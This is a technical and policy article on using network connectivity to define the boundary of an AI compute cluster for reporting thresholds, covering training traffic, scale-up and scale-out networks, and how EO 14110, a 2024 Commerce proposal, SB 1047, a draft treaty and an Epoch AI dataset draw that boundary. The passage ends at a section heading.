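# Network connectivity as the boundary of a single AI compute cluster

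## What is an AI compute cluster, and why does its boundary matter?

An AI compute cluster is a group of computers on a fast shared network whose chips can work together on one calculation. Companies use the largest clusters to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and use others to run finished models for customers. Some laws and policy proposals would require anyone with a large enough cluster to register it or report it to a government. Such a rule needs a capacity threshold and a way to decide which machines to count together. Several rules and proposals treat machines as one cluster if fast enough network links connect them. Whether that test is sensible depends on what AI chips send one another and how often.

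### From chip to campus

The basic part of a cluster is the accelerator, a chip for AI calculations. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100. A node is one computer with its own processors, accelerators and network ports. NVIDIA lists H100 nodes with four or eight GPUs. Nodes sit in racks, and racks fill a data hall, a room that usually has its own power and cooling. A data-center building holds one or more halls, and a campus is several such buildings on one site.

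A single training job can need more GPUs than one building can hold. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta joins GPUs in several nearby buildings into one training network. The delay between GPUs in this network grows with distance. Compared with the delay within a rack, it is 7 times as long between racks in one zone (a section of a building's network), 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings.

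Computing capacity is measured in operations per second, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote it in teraFLOPS, or trillions of floating-point operations (operations on numbers with a decimal point) per second. The figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100, for example, does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

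Network speeds are easier to get wrong. Engineers usually state them in bits per second but state amounts of data in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) carries at most 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way. NVIDIA gives the speed of NVLink, its direct connection between GPUs, as 900 GB/s, which is the total for both directions. That is 450 GB/s, or 3,600 Gbit/s, each way, so NVLink is 36 times as fast as the 100 Gbit/s link, not nine times as fast, as comparing 900 with 100 would suggest.

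### How one training run becomes network traffic

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters, which training changes in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's errors (these values are the gradients), and adjust the parameters accordingly. No single chip can do this for a large model. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Life of a Token* that the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model alone take up about 200 GB of memory, and training often takes four to ten times as much. An H100 chip has 80 GB. Engineers therefore divide the work among chips, in four main ways.

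Data parallelism gives every chip, or every group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. The copies pool their gradients before each update, which keeps them identical.

Pipeline parallelism cuts the model's stack of layers into stages. Each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, and gradients come back the other way.

Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer across chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and the chips have to combine these results before the computation can continue.

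Expert parallelism is used for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token (a word or part of one) to one or a few of many sub-networks. The sub-networks sit on different chips, so each token's data travels to the chips that hold its selected sub-networks and back.

Avesani and colleagues calculated the traffic on eight GPUs for a model of about 128 million parameters, the size of the early language model GPT-2. Current large models are thousands of times bigger, so the contrast between the rows below matters more than the absolute amounts.

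| Way of dividing the work | What the chips exchange | How often | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for the whole model | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward, gradients back, between neighboring stages | Once each way per mini-batch (the text that the chips process at one time) | 50 MB each way |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results inside a layer | Four times per layer: every 1.5 milliseconds on the way forward, every 3 on the way back | 50 MB each time |
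| Expert parallelism | Token data | Four times per mixture-of-experts layer | 44 MB from each chip each time |

The amounts are within a factor of six of each other. The frequencies are not remotely alike, and a little arithmetic on these figures shows how much that matters. A common way to combine a block of *M* bytes among *p* chips is a ring, in which each chip passes pieces to its neighbor, and every chip then sends 2*M*(*p* − 1)/*p* bytes in total. With eight chips that is 1.75*M*. For tensor parallelism it comes to about 88 MB every 1.5 milliseconds, or some 470 Gbit/s out of each chip for as long as the forward pass lasts. For data parallelism it comes to 448 MB per update. At the processing speed that Avesani and colleagues measured on one GPU, an update takes about 0.6 seconds, so the average is near 6 Gbit/s. (The average hides bursts. Training traffic can fill a link for some milliseconds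 and then leave it almost idle while the chips calculate.)

Analyses of larger models give different shares but a similar ordering. In one training workload that Huawei (2025) described in a conference presentation, tensor parallelism produced 1,350 GB of traffic and sequence parallelism, a closely related method that splits the text sequence across chips, produced 8,573 GB. Together they made up 99% of the total. Expert parallelism produced 42 GB, data parallelism 40 GB and pipeline parallelism 11 GB. An older analysis of GPT models, *Rail-only* (2023), put tensor parallelism at over 75% of the data sent.

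Engineers therefore keep the chips of a tensor-parallel group on the shortest and fastest links, usually within one node. According to *InfiniteHBD* (2025), AI data centers have two kinds of network for this reason. The scale-up network offers terabits per second to each GPU over a short range and carries tensor and expert parallelism. The scale-out network offers hundreds of gigabits per second across the data center and carries most of the remaining traffic. *UB-Mesh* (2025) goes further by proposing a design that favors short-range connections over equal bandwidth between all nodes.

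Most of the traffic that reaches the wider network is data-parallel. *MonkeyTree* (2026) reports that it is 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for a Llama model and 29.4 times for a GPT model. Individual pipeline transfers are still large. The size of each is the product of the number of sequences, their length, the model's width (the number of values it holds per token) and the bytes per value. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) finds that this size often exceeds 32 MB. For example, a single sequence of 2,048 tokens in a model 8,192 values wide takes 34 MB at two bytes per value.

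Sorting the traffic this way lets the Meta system spread one job across buildings. Salpekar and colleagues ran an experiment on 98,000 GPUs, and their design runs 10 to 20 copies of the model on a cluster of that size, each on thousands of GPUs. Each copy stays inside one building, along with all its delay-sensitive traffic. The copies exchange only gradients between buildings, once per training step, or about every 20 seconds.

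### Running the finished model

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and the operator runs many copies of the model to answer users. One copy may still need several chips, which exchange data much as they do in training. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism within such a copy.

Copies of a model that only answer questions have very little to send each other. Data-parallel training needs a network because the copies must pool their gradients, but answering questions produces no gradients, so each copy can handle its own users without data from the others. The remaining traffic is mostly the text of questions and answers, plus what is needed to spread the load and occasionally load a new version of the model. This is reasoning from how the computation works, and real services may share more, such as stored intermediate results.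 Still, it implies that two halls full of chips can serve customers about equally well whether the link between them has low or high bandwidth, whereas a training run across both halls would suffer badly with low bandwidth.

### From 10^20 operations per second to a number of chips

The best worked example of a threshold is in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and it counted machines as one cluster if they were in the same data center and connected by links of over 100 Gbit/s.

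How many chips is that? NVIDIA's specification for the H100 gives 1,979 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 for 8-bit ones, both with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* (2026), a hardware page from a German university computing service, explains the asterisk: the figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in a suitably thinned-out model, and the ordinary "dense" values are half as large. An H100 therefore does about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and

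10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips.

That is about 12,600 nodes of eight chips, and at the H100's maximum of 700 watts the chips alone would draw about 71 megawatts. The count falls to about 50,500 chips with dense 8-bit numbers, and to about 25,300 with NVIDIA's headline 8-bit figure. If a rule doesn't specify the number format, the hardware needed to reach the same threshold can therefore differ by a factor of four, even before networking is considered. Newer chips are faster, so fewer are needed.

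Now take 120,000 H100s and stay with dense 16-bit operations. As one cluster they have a capacity of 1.19 × 10^20 operations per second, which is over the threshold. As two clusters of 60,000 they have 0.59 × 10^20 each, and neither has to report. The chips, the owner and the electricity bill are the same in both cases. The trick scales, too: a million H100s in ten equal groups would come to 0.99 × 10^20 per group, and an enormous fleet would drop out of the register entirely. (At 8 bits, each group of 60,000 would cross the threshold by itself. A different choice of number format moves the problem to other fleet sizes without removing it.)

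### What could mark the boundary

A regulator has at least five candidates.

- The site: count everything at one address, which is simple, but splits a job that spans two sites and lumps together unrelated tenants in a shared building.
- The owner: count everything one company holds, wherever it is, including machines that could never work on the same training run.
- The power supply: count the machines behind one grid connection, which an outsider can often locate, though a shared substation is no evidence of a shared data link.
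- The network: count the machines that fast enough links connect.
- The workload: count the machines that are running one job, which comes closest to what a regulator of training cares about, except that an operator can start, stop and rearrange jobs by software.

Network connectivity is an appealing way to define a cluster because it tracks whether machines *can* share one job. Site, ownership and power supply are at best loosely related to that. The workload shows only what the machines are doing today, and a regulator who wants warning of a large training run would want to know about the capacity beforehand. Cables and switches also take longer to change than a job schedule does.

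The criterion has to include indirect connections, since most chips in a cluster never exchange data directly. *Rail-only* found no traffic between more than 99% of GPU pairs in a training run. A rule that counted only direct exchanges between chips would split a single job into fragments, which is why the American order referred to machines that are "transitively connected", meaning joined directly or through other connected machines.

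How fast a link has to be is harder to settle. Avesani and colleagues trained their GPT-2-sized model by data parallelism on seven nodes, each with one GPU, over 10 Gbit/s links. The seven GPUs together processed text 4.7 times as fast as one, and spent about a quarter of each step exchanging gradients. They warn against applying those numbers to modern clusters, and a large model would send far more data. Even so, the slow network made the shared job less efficient without preventing it, so any single cutoff speed has to be set somewhere along a gradual decline in efficiency.

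## Which of a cluster's networks should mark its boundary?

An accelerator in a large cluster usually connects to a scale-up network, a scale-out network and a front-end network. Each network links it to a different set of machines, so a connectivity rule has to specify which network counts.

### Three networks in one cluster

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that has all three. It contains about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs, which belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

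The scale-up network is NVLink. Each rack holds 36 GPUs, and switch chips in the rack connect every GPU to every other. Meta connects the switches of two racks with cables to form one group of 72 GPUs. (NVIDIA's own version puts all 72 in a single rack.) NVIDIA lists NVLink at 1,800 GB/s per GPU for this generation and describes the figure as bidirectional in its post on the GB200 rack, so the rate each way is 900 GB/s, or 7,200 Gbit/s.

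The scale-out network, or back end, connects GPUs that are not joined by NVLink. Each GPU has two 400 Gbit/s network cards, and three levels of switches carry data between any two GPUs in the cluster. A message may cross several switches and share links with other traffic, so its speed and delay vary more than on NVLink.

The front-end network is ordinary Ethernet, with 200 Gbit/s per GPU. The GPUs need it to reach the storage that holds the training data and the servers that prepare the data.

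| | Scale-up | Scale-out | Front-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it connects | The 72 GPUs of one group | All GPUs in the cluster | GPU nodes, storage and other servers |
| Reach at Meta | Two racks | The whole cluster, across five buildings | Whatever else the operator attaches |
| Switches | NVLink switches in the racks | Three levels of network switches | Ethernet switches |
| Rate per GPU, each way | 7,200 Gbit/s | 800 Gbit/s | 200 Gbit/s |
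| Relative to the front end | 36 | 4 | 1 |

NVLink is thus nine times as fast as the back end, which is four times as fast as the front end.

The factor of nine also appears in other generations. *Opus* (Ding and Kataria, 2026) describes nodes of H200 GPUs, close relatives of the H100, in which each GPU has a 400 Gbit/s card and 3,600 Gbit/s of NVLink. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a scale-out rate of 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) per GPU, and NVLink runs at 14.4 Tbit/s each way. Google's latest training chip has a wider gap, with 19.2 Tbit/s of scale-up bandwidth and 400 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. The ratio is 48 to 1, or 24 to 1 if Google's figure adds both directions together, as NVIDIA's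 does.

There is a real engineering break between the scale-up and scale-out networks, because some work runs well on the first and badly on the second. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Eight chips share each layer by tensor parallelism and process 8,192 tokens together. To combine their partial results once, each chip has to send about 470 MB. Doing that in one to two milliseconds takes 235 to 470 GB/s per chip. A Blackwell GPU has 900 GB/s of scale-up bandwidth over NVLink, but only 100 GB/s of scale-out bandwidth on Meta's back end.

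### What each choice does to the count

Xu and colleagues put the peak speed of a Blackwell B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the boundary is the scale-up network, one of Meta's clusters has

72 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^17 operations per second,

which is about 620 times below the 10^20 threshold. The site holds around 1,150 such clusters and Meta reports none of them. If the boundary is the scale-out network, there is one cluster with

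83,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations per second,

nearly twice the threshold.

The scale-up boundary also splits training runs arbitrarily. Xu and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take 8,125 B200s or 7,925 of Google's Ironwood chips, assuming that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. The B200s would be split into scale-up groups of 72, while Google can put up to 9,216 Ironwood chips in a single group. The same training run would therefore require 113 clusters with B200s but only one with Ironwood chips.

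A boundary at the front-end network has the opposite fault, because it could include too much. Operators use this network to connect their GPUs to the rest of their business. According to Google Cloud, Google's version, Jupiter, gives its AI racks access to compute and storage services. How far such a network extends depends on the provider, but its purpose doesn't limit it to one training system. The boundary might therefore include a provider's entire region (a set of nearby data centers that customers choose as one location), with all the accelerators used to run chatbots and all those that unrelated customers rent.

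A simple speed test would not exclude the front end either. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) notes that 100 Gbit/s was the usual upper limit for links in conventional data centers when Google built its fourth generation of AI chips. Meta's front end now has twice that for each GPU. Speed is also a poor guide to which of the faster networks a link belongs to. NVIDIA divides a Blackwell GPU's NVLink bandwidth among 18 links, so each link carries 400 Gbit/s each way, as much as one of Meta's back-end cards.

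### Scale-up groups are growing

The scale-up network is becoming harder to dismiss as the cluster's boundary because its groups are growing. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) report in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* that GPU makers went from 8 to 72 chips per group in five years, and that published plans reach 1,152.

Google far exceeds that with its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs. Ironwood, announced in 2025, allows 9,216 chips in a scale-up group, and its 2026 successor, TPU 8t, allows 9,600, according to Google Cloud. Google can build such large groups partly because it arranges the chips in a torus, a grid whose edges wrap around. Each chip has links to its immediate neighbors and passes on data meant for chips farther away, so Google doesn't have to link every chip directly to every other or put them all behind one layer of switches. McClure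 and colleagues observe that torus networks have grown to sizes comparable with scale-out networks.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 accelerators with optical links throughout. Several open specifications for scale-up networks, including UALink, allow groups of up to 1,024 accelerators. Xu and colleagues mention one, SUE-T, whose addressing could cover about 16,000, though nobody has shown that it works at that size.

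NVIDIA's groups used to end at the rack because their links were copper, which carries signals as fast as NVLink's only over short distances. The NVLink connections in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs use 5,000 copper cables, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). In March 2026 NVIDIA announced the NVL576, which joins eight racks of 72 GPUs through a second layer of NVLink switches, using copper and optical links. NVIDIA has built a working prototype of it from GB200 hardware. The NVL1152, planned for later, has eight denser racks of 144 GPUs each. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball's *Nvidia* (2026), these two machines are the first in which NVIDIA uses co-packaged optics (optical transmitters built into the same package as the chip) in the scale-up network. Distance limits the size of a group much less when the links are optical.

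The table compares these groups with the threshold. Each 16-bit figure is the number of chips multiplied by the speed that Xu and colleagues list. For the 4-bit rows, the TPU figure is Google's own, and the NVIDIA figures are based on The Decoder's report of 10^17 operations per second for one Rubin Ultra GPU.

| Scale-up group | Chips | Operations per second | Number format | Share of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
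| NVIDIA GB200 | 72 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 16-bit | 0.16% |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | 384 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 16-bit | 0.3% |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 16-bit | 21% |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 4-bit | 121% |
| NVIDIA NVL576 (announced) | 576 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 4-bit | 58% |
| NVIDIA NVL1152 (announced), at Rubin Ultra speed | 1,152 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 4-bit | 115% |

The 4-bit rows make the newer machines look faster than 16-bit figures would. If speed halves each time the number length doubles, as it does between 8 and 16 bits on the H100, a TPU 8t group would reach about 3 × 10^19 on 16-bit numbers and stay below the threshold. But under a rule that counts 4-bit operations, a single scale-up group can already be a reportable cluster, and eight NVIDIA racks may soon be one.

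Product names can be misleading here. In 2025, NVIDIA used "NVL576" for a system with 144 GPU packages, counting the four pieces of silicon in each, according to Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026). The NVL576 of 2026 has 576 packages, four times as many. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD has 1,152 GPUs, like the NVL1152, but the POD's GPUs are in sixteen separate NVLink groups, and a scale-out network connects those groups.

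Engineers have some reason not to keep enlarging these groups. Devraj and colleagues timed about 300,000 exchanges among GPUs during training and found that the chips often reach the same exchange hundreds of microseconds apart or more, even with identical work to do. All of them must then wait for the slowest. In groups of eight, this waiting took up nearly 40% of the time spent on tensor-parallel communication. They calculate that the waiting grows with the size of the group, and that going from 72 to 144 GPUs would add as much communication time as doubling the bandwidth saves. They recommend somewhat smaller groups with faster links. NVIDIA plans larger groups, however, so I would not count on this to keep them within a single rack.

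### Rails and chassis

Two features of real hardware make it harder for a rule to distinguish between the networks. One is the use of rails, a common way to wire the scale-out network. If the GPUs in each node are numbered from one to eight, all the number ones in the cluster connect to one set of switches, all the number twos to another, and so on, which gives eight rails. Ding and Kataria describe this layout as the standard for large training systems, because most of the traffic between nodes runs between GPUs with the same number.

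Many such networks have a further layer of switches that joins the rails. A rail-only design leaves that layer out to save money and power. GPU 3 in one node then has no path through the scale-out network to GPU 5 in another. It has to pass its data over NVLink to GPU 5 in its own node, which sends it along rail 5.

Suppose an operator wires 120,000 H100s this way, and a regulator traces only the scale-out switches from chip to chip. The regulator would find eight separate networks of 15,000 GPUs, each with about 1.5 × 10^19 operations per second, or 15% of the threshold, even though the whole system can train one model. The error disappears if the rule treats each node as a single machine, because every node has a port on all eight rails.

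Ding and Kataria propose replacing the ordinary switches in each rail with optical circuit switches, which would make tracing harder still. These switches connect each port to only one other port at a time, and the connections change between phases of a training step. In their tests and simulations, with up to 2,048 GPUs, this lengthened a training step by less than 6.7% when switching took no more than 100 milliseconds. An inspector who recorded the active connections at one moment would miss most of the pairs that the network can join. A rule for such a system has to count the connections that the switches can make as well as those in use.

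The other difficulty is the word "chassis", the metal enclosure of a piece of equipment. A drafter might describe the network between servers as "links between chassis". That works for eight-GPU H100 servers, because NVLink stays inside the enclosure. But slides from NVIDIA (2025) show a 72-GPU rack with 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays, all joined by NVLink. If each tray is a chassis, the phrase also covers the scale-up network. Lockwood, however, uses "chassis" for a block of eighteen compute blades in NVIDIA's denser Kyber rack, and in that sense the phrase excludes links between blades in the same block. UALink raises the same issue, since *Analyzing Reverse Address Translation Overheads in Multi-GPU Scale-Up Pods* (2026) describes groups that extend over separate nodes.

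For most clusters this makes no difference to the total, because the scale-out network already joins the trays. It matters when the two complications meet. In a rail-only system built from racks of 72 GPUs, with one rail for each position in the rack, a tray of four GPUs touches only four of the 72 rails. Without the NVLink connections between trays, the system falls into 18 pieces. With them, it is one cluster. So a rule should include scale-up links, and should do so deliberately, not through an accident of wording. (It should not ask operators to list them one by one, though. At 18 links per GPU, a single Blackwell rack has 1,296.)

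### The scale-out network, or any network that can carry the job?

The best argument for using the scale-out network as the boundary is that operators build it for joint training and spend a lot of money on it. NVIDIA's standard GB200 design provided 400 Gbit/s per GPU. Meta wanted 800, so it gave each GPU its own CPU instead of having two GPUs share one, as in the standard design. Ardestani and colleagues explain that Meta expected the cluster to become part of a much larger one, where the extra bandwidth would be worthwhile. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google likewise derived the bandwidth of Virgo, its new scale-out network, from the needs of training models with trillions of parameters. An operator who only wants to serve many small copies of a model has much less reason to spend this money. The extent of the scale-out network is therefore decent evidence of the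 largest training run the operator had in mind.

The largest possible training run may extend beyond a single network. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports that a single Virgo network connects more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center. Google Cloud says its software can now use more than a million TPUs in one training cluster. On those figures, a boundary around one data center's Virgo network could leave out most of the chips in a job.

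A rule could instead count every network that can carry a joint job, whatever the operator calls it. This is closer to the regulator's actual concern, and it deals with rail-only systems and giant TPU groups without special clauses. The trouble is that "can carry" excludes very little. Consider Meta's front end and the 405-billion-parameter Llama again. Xu and colleagues derive from Meta's published setup that one copy of the model occupied 128 chips. At two bytes per value, the gradients of a copy come to 810 GB, or 6.3 GB per chip. Pooling them in a ring makes each chip send about twice that:

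- over the back end, at 100 GB/s: 12.7 ÷ 100 ≈ 0.13 seconds;
- over the front end, at 25 GB/s: 12.7 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.5 seconds.

The Meta job that ran across several buildings pooled gradients between copies of the model about every 20 seconds. At that pace, moving the exchange to the front end would take half a second out of every 20, or 2.5%, even if the chips sat idle during it. This estimate is favorable because it assumes that every GPU can use its full 200 Gbit/s at once. A front end also carries storage traffic and may be oversubscribed, meaning that its upper layers can't carry everything the machines below could send. But even with a tenth of the bandwidth, the exchange would take only five seconds. Only the 128 chips within each copy of the model would need a faster network between them.

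Drawing the boundary between the scale-up and scale-out networks follows a sharp technical difference but splits training systems into fragments. Drawing it between the scale-out and front-end networks puts it in a useful place, but those networks differ only in degree, and the difference may not matter much for exchanging gradients.

The scale-out network is still the better starting point, because the alternative would include whole regions of machines that nobody intends to use together. But the rule should also treat each scale-up group as one machine, so that a large TPU group counts even without a scale-out network and a rail-only system counts as one cluster. It should also include any front-end network with enough bandwidth to train across, or operators could avoid the boundary by relabeling a scale-out network as a front-end network. This requires a bandwidth threshold, which at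 Meta would have to fall between 200 and 800 Gbit/s per GPU to include the back-end network and exclude the front-end network.

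## How have laws, proposals and datasets drawn the boundary?

The bandwidth cutoffs in definitions written by governments and advocates range from 25 to 300 Gbit/s, and some definitions have no cutoff. The rest of the wording often matters more than the cutoff. Some texts count machines together only if they share both a site and a fast network, while others accept either one.

### Executive Order 14110

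The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". Each report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. Commerce was supposed to write the technical definition. Until it did, a temporary one applied, which the Federal Register text of the order gives in three conditions:

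- the machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- they are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- together they have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

All three conditions had to hold. Two groups of machines were therefore separate clusters if no fast link joined them, even in the same data center, or if they were in different data centers, even with a fast link between them.

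The order defines many terms, including "integer operation" and "watermarking", but not "datacenter". A company with four buildings on one site could therefore have argued that it had either one data center or four.

A company that stayed below the cluster threshold could still have to report a large training run, because the order separately covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the computing took place. A cluster exactly at the threshold performs that many operations in just under 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of full speed. A cluster half as large takes twice as long. The cluster report therefore served mostly to notify the government about the hardware before anyone had trained a model on it.

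The cluster definition mattered more in another part of the order, which directed Commerce to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that might help in cyberattacks. Under the temporary test, a model counted only if it both took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster that met the three conditions above. If a foreign customer had split a training run between two data centers, each capable of 0.6 × 10^20 operations per second, neither cluster would have reached the capacity threshold, and the cloud company would not have had to report the run, however large it was.

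President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 ended both uses of the definition.

### Commerce's proposal of 2024

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed its own definition in a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under the proposal, machines form one cluster if "data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s connects them "transitively", and the size threshold is a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. The proposal tripled the earlier definition's speed cutoff and dropped its condition about a single data center.

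BIS gave no reason for either change. It listed the new figures as "proposed updated collection parameters" and invited comments. It also wrote that it had included the order's technical conditions, but only the new cluster conditions appear in the draft regulation.

The higher cutoff means that fewer links count, but dropping the single-data-center requirement lets more sites belong to one cluster, and for the largest systems this is the bigger change. Meta, for example, has a cluster of 83,000 GPUs in five buildings. If each building is a data center, the order would have treated them as five clusters, each performing about 0.37 × 10^20 operations per second on average (for 16-bit numbers), and all well below the threshold. Under the proposal, they would be one cluster with 1.9 × 10^20, which Meta would have to report.

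The missing clause also limited how far a cluster could extend. "Transitively connected" allows a chain of links to continue for as long as each link is fast enough. Under the order, the chain had to stop at the data center, but under the proposal it could run from campus to campus and, in principle, through all of a company's data centers. The only remaining limit is the phrase "data center networking". If that means a network inside a data center, the old limit survives in a weaker form, but if it means the kind of equipment that data centers use, a link between two cities may qualify. The notice does little to clarify which meaning applies, because BIS wrote "data center networking" in the regulation and just "networking" in its summary of the same definition.

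BIS may have chosen the higher cutoff, 300 Gbit/s, because it separates front-end from back-end networks, though this is a guess based on the hardware. Meta's front-end network runs at 200 Gbit/s per GPU and its back-end cards at 400 Gbit/s each, so both exceed 100 Gbit/s but only the back-end cards exceed 300 Gbit/s.

The BIS proposal also settled two questions about how to calculate capacity that the order had left open. It measures capacity "without sparsity", which rules out NVIDIA's headline figures for the H100. It counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do. But it doesn't specify a number format.

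Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of any such cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It would have responded to each notification with questions. These had to cover training activities, ownership and protection of the model's parameters, safety tests, and other matters of safety or national security. The network's layout was not a required topic, though BIS could have asked about it. A company would have had to decide for itself where its cluster ended, and might never have had to show BIS how it had decided.

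The proposal was meant to carry out the 2023 order, so the revocation took away the instruction behind it.

### California's SB 1047

An earlier version of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, left out the single data center requirement before the Commerce proposal did. Its definition, which appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047*, kept the order's thresholds of over 100 Gbit/s and 10^20 operations per second but did not mention where the machines were located. It also required that the cluster "can be used for training artificial intelligence".

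It was broader than either federal text because it accepted slower links than the Commerce proposal and, unlike the order, set no limit on the distance between machines. The test was whether the machines could train a model, so a fleet built to serve chatbots would qualify if its links were fast enough.

SB 1047 also attached heavier consequences to being counted as a cluster than the federal texts did, which required the owner to report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's later analysis, *SB 1047*, describes "know your customer" duties for cluster operators, including the ability to shut down resources that someone was using to train an advanced model. If a reporting rule defines a cluster too broadly, the result is some unnecessary paperwork, but under this bill an operator might have had to check the identity of customers who rented only a few machines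 at the edge of a large network.

The bill never became law. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records that the Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 16 on August 28, 2024, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, and the Governor vetoed it on September 29. Legislators had amended it again on August 22, so the definition at the committee stage may differ in detail from the one in the version the Governor vetoed.

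### A draft treaty with alternative tests

A much broader definition appears in a draft treaty published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would limit training and large groups of chips, and it calls such a group a "covered chip cluster".

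The size threshold is 16 H100s or their equivalent, which comes to 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The threshold in the American texts is about 6,300 times higher. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they meet *any* of these conditions:

- they are physically co-located;
- the bandwidth between separate computers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s;
- they are "networked to perform workloads together".

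The order joined its conditions with "and", while the treaty uses "or". An operator who wants two groups of machines to count as separate clusters only had to fail one condition under the order, but has to fail all of them under the treaty.

The draft's examples help clarify words that the definition leaves vague. One is three servers of eight H100s each "residing in the same building". So "co-located" includes at least servers in the same building, and they count together even if no cable connects them. Two such servers fall outside the definition because they have exactly 16 chips, and it requires more than 16. Other examples are a single NVIDIA rack of 72 GPUs, Huawei's CloudMatrix384, and every supercomputer.

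The bandwidth test excludes almost nothing that an AI company would build. A node of eight H200 GPUs, each with a 400 Gbit/s card, can send 3,200 Gbit/s, or 128 times the treaty's cutoff. Front-end networks also easily exceed the cutoff.

With such a low threshold, though, a single rack of Meta's GPUs is already over the limit, so it doesn't matter whether two halls of them form one cluster. The network tests matter instead for people who scatter chips. Someone who puts two eight-chip H100 servers in each of a hundred buildings owns 1,600 chips, but no building has more than 16, so the co-location test misses them all. The bandwidth test counts them as one cluster if the links are fast enough. The workload test does so even over slow links, provided that the owner connected them for shared work. The 10 Gbit/s training experiment of Avesani and colleagues shows that slow links can carry shared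 work, though not very efficiently.

The treaty also avoids the problem of number formats, which the American texts do not adjust for. It measures chips by Total Processing Performance, which multiplies the number of dense operations per second (in trillions) by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its Total Processing Performance is 990 × 16 = 15,840. On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast but each operation counts half as much, so the result is practically the same.

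The draft treaty defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the threshold. Read literally, the first half covers any 17 H100s in the world, connected or not. That would make the definition of a networked cluster pointless, so the drafters presumably meant something narrower. The definition also doesn't mention ownership, so the building test would count unrelated tenants' servers as one cluster. The treaty is a private proposal without legal force, and its drafters expect the limits to change. In a note beside the definitions, they call the current threshold likely safe "for some time yet".

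### A dataset that counts the campus

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public dataset of GPU clusters. Like a regulator, it has to decide where a cluster ends, but it can't require operators to share their wiring plans. It counts accelerators that stand "on a continuous campus without significant physical separation". Epoch AI notes that operators sometimes link the chips with high-bandwidth hardware, and calls the result an AI supercomputer, but a cluster doesn't need this hardware to be included in the dataset.

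This choice fits the evidence. Epoch AI works from news articles, press releases, research papers and existing lists, which often report the location, the owner and the number of chips but are much less likely to report the bandwidth between two buildings. However, the choice also means that the dataset can merge machines that have never been able to work on the same job, and that it splits a training system whose parts are in different cities.

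To pass the size test, a cluster that started up within the study period had to have at least 1% of the performance of the largest known cluster on that day. For systems after 2024, the minimum is the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, which Epoch AI describes as 1% of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. The leading cluster was therefore equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Whether it exceeded the threshold in the US executive order depended on the number format. Its performance was 0.99 × 10^20 operations per second on dense 16-bit numbers, just below the threshold, and 1.98 × 10^20 on 8-bit numbers.

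### Counting by volume

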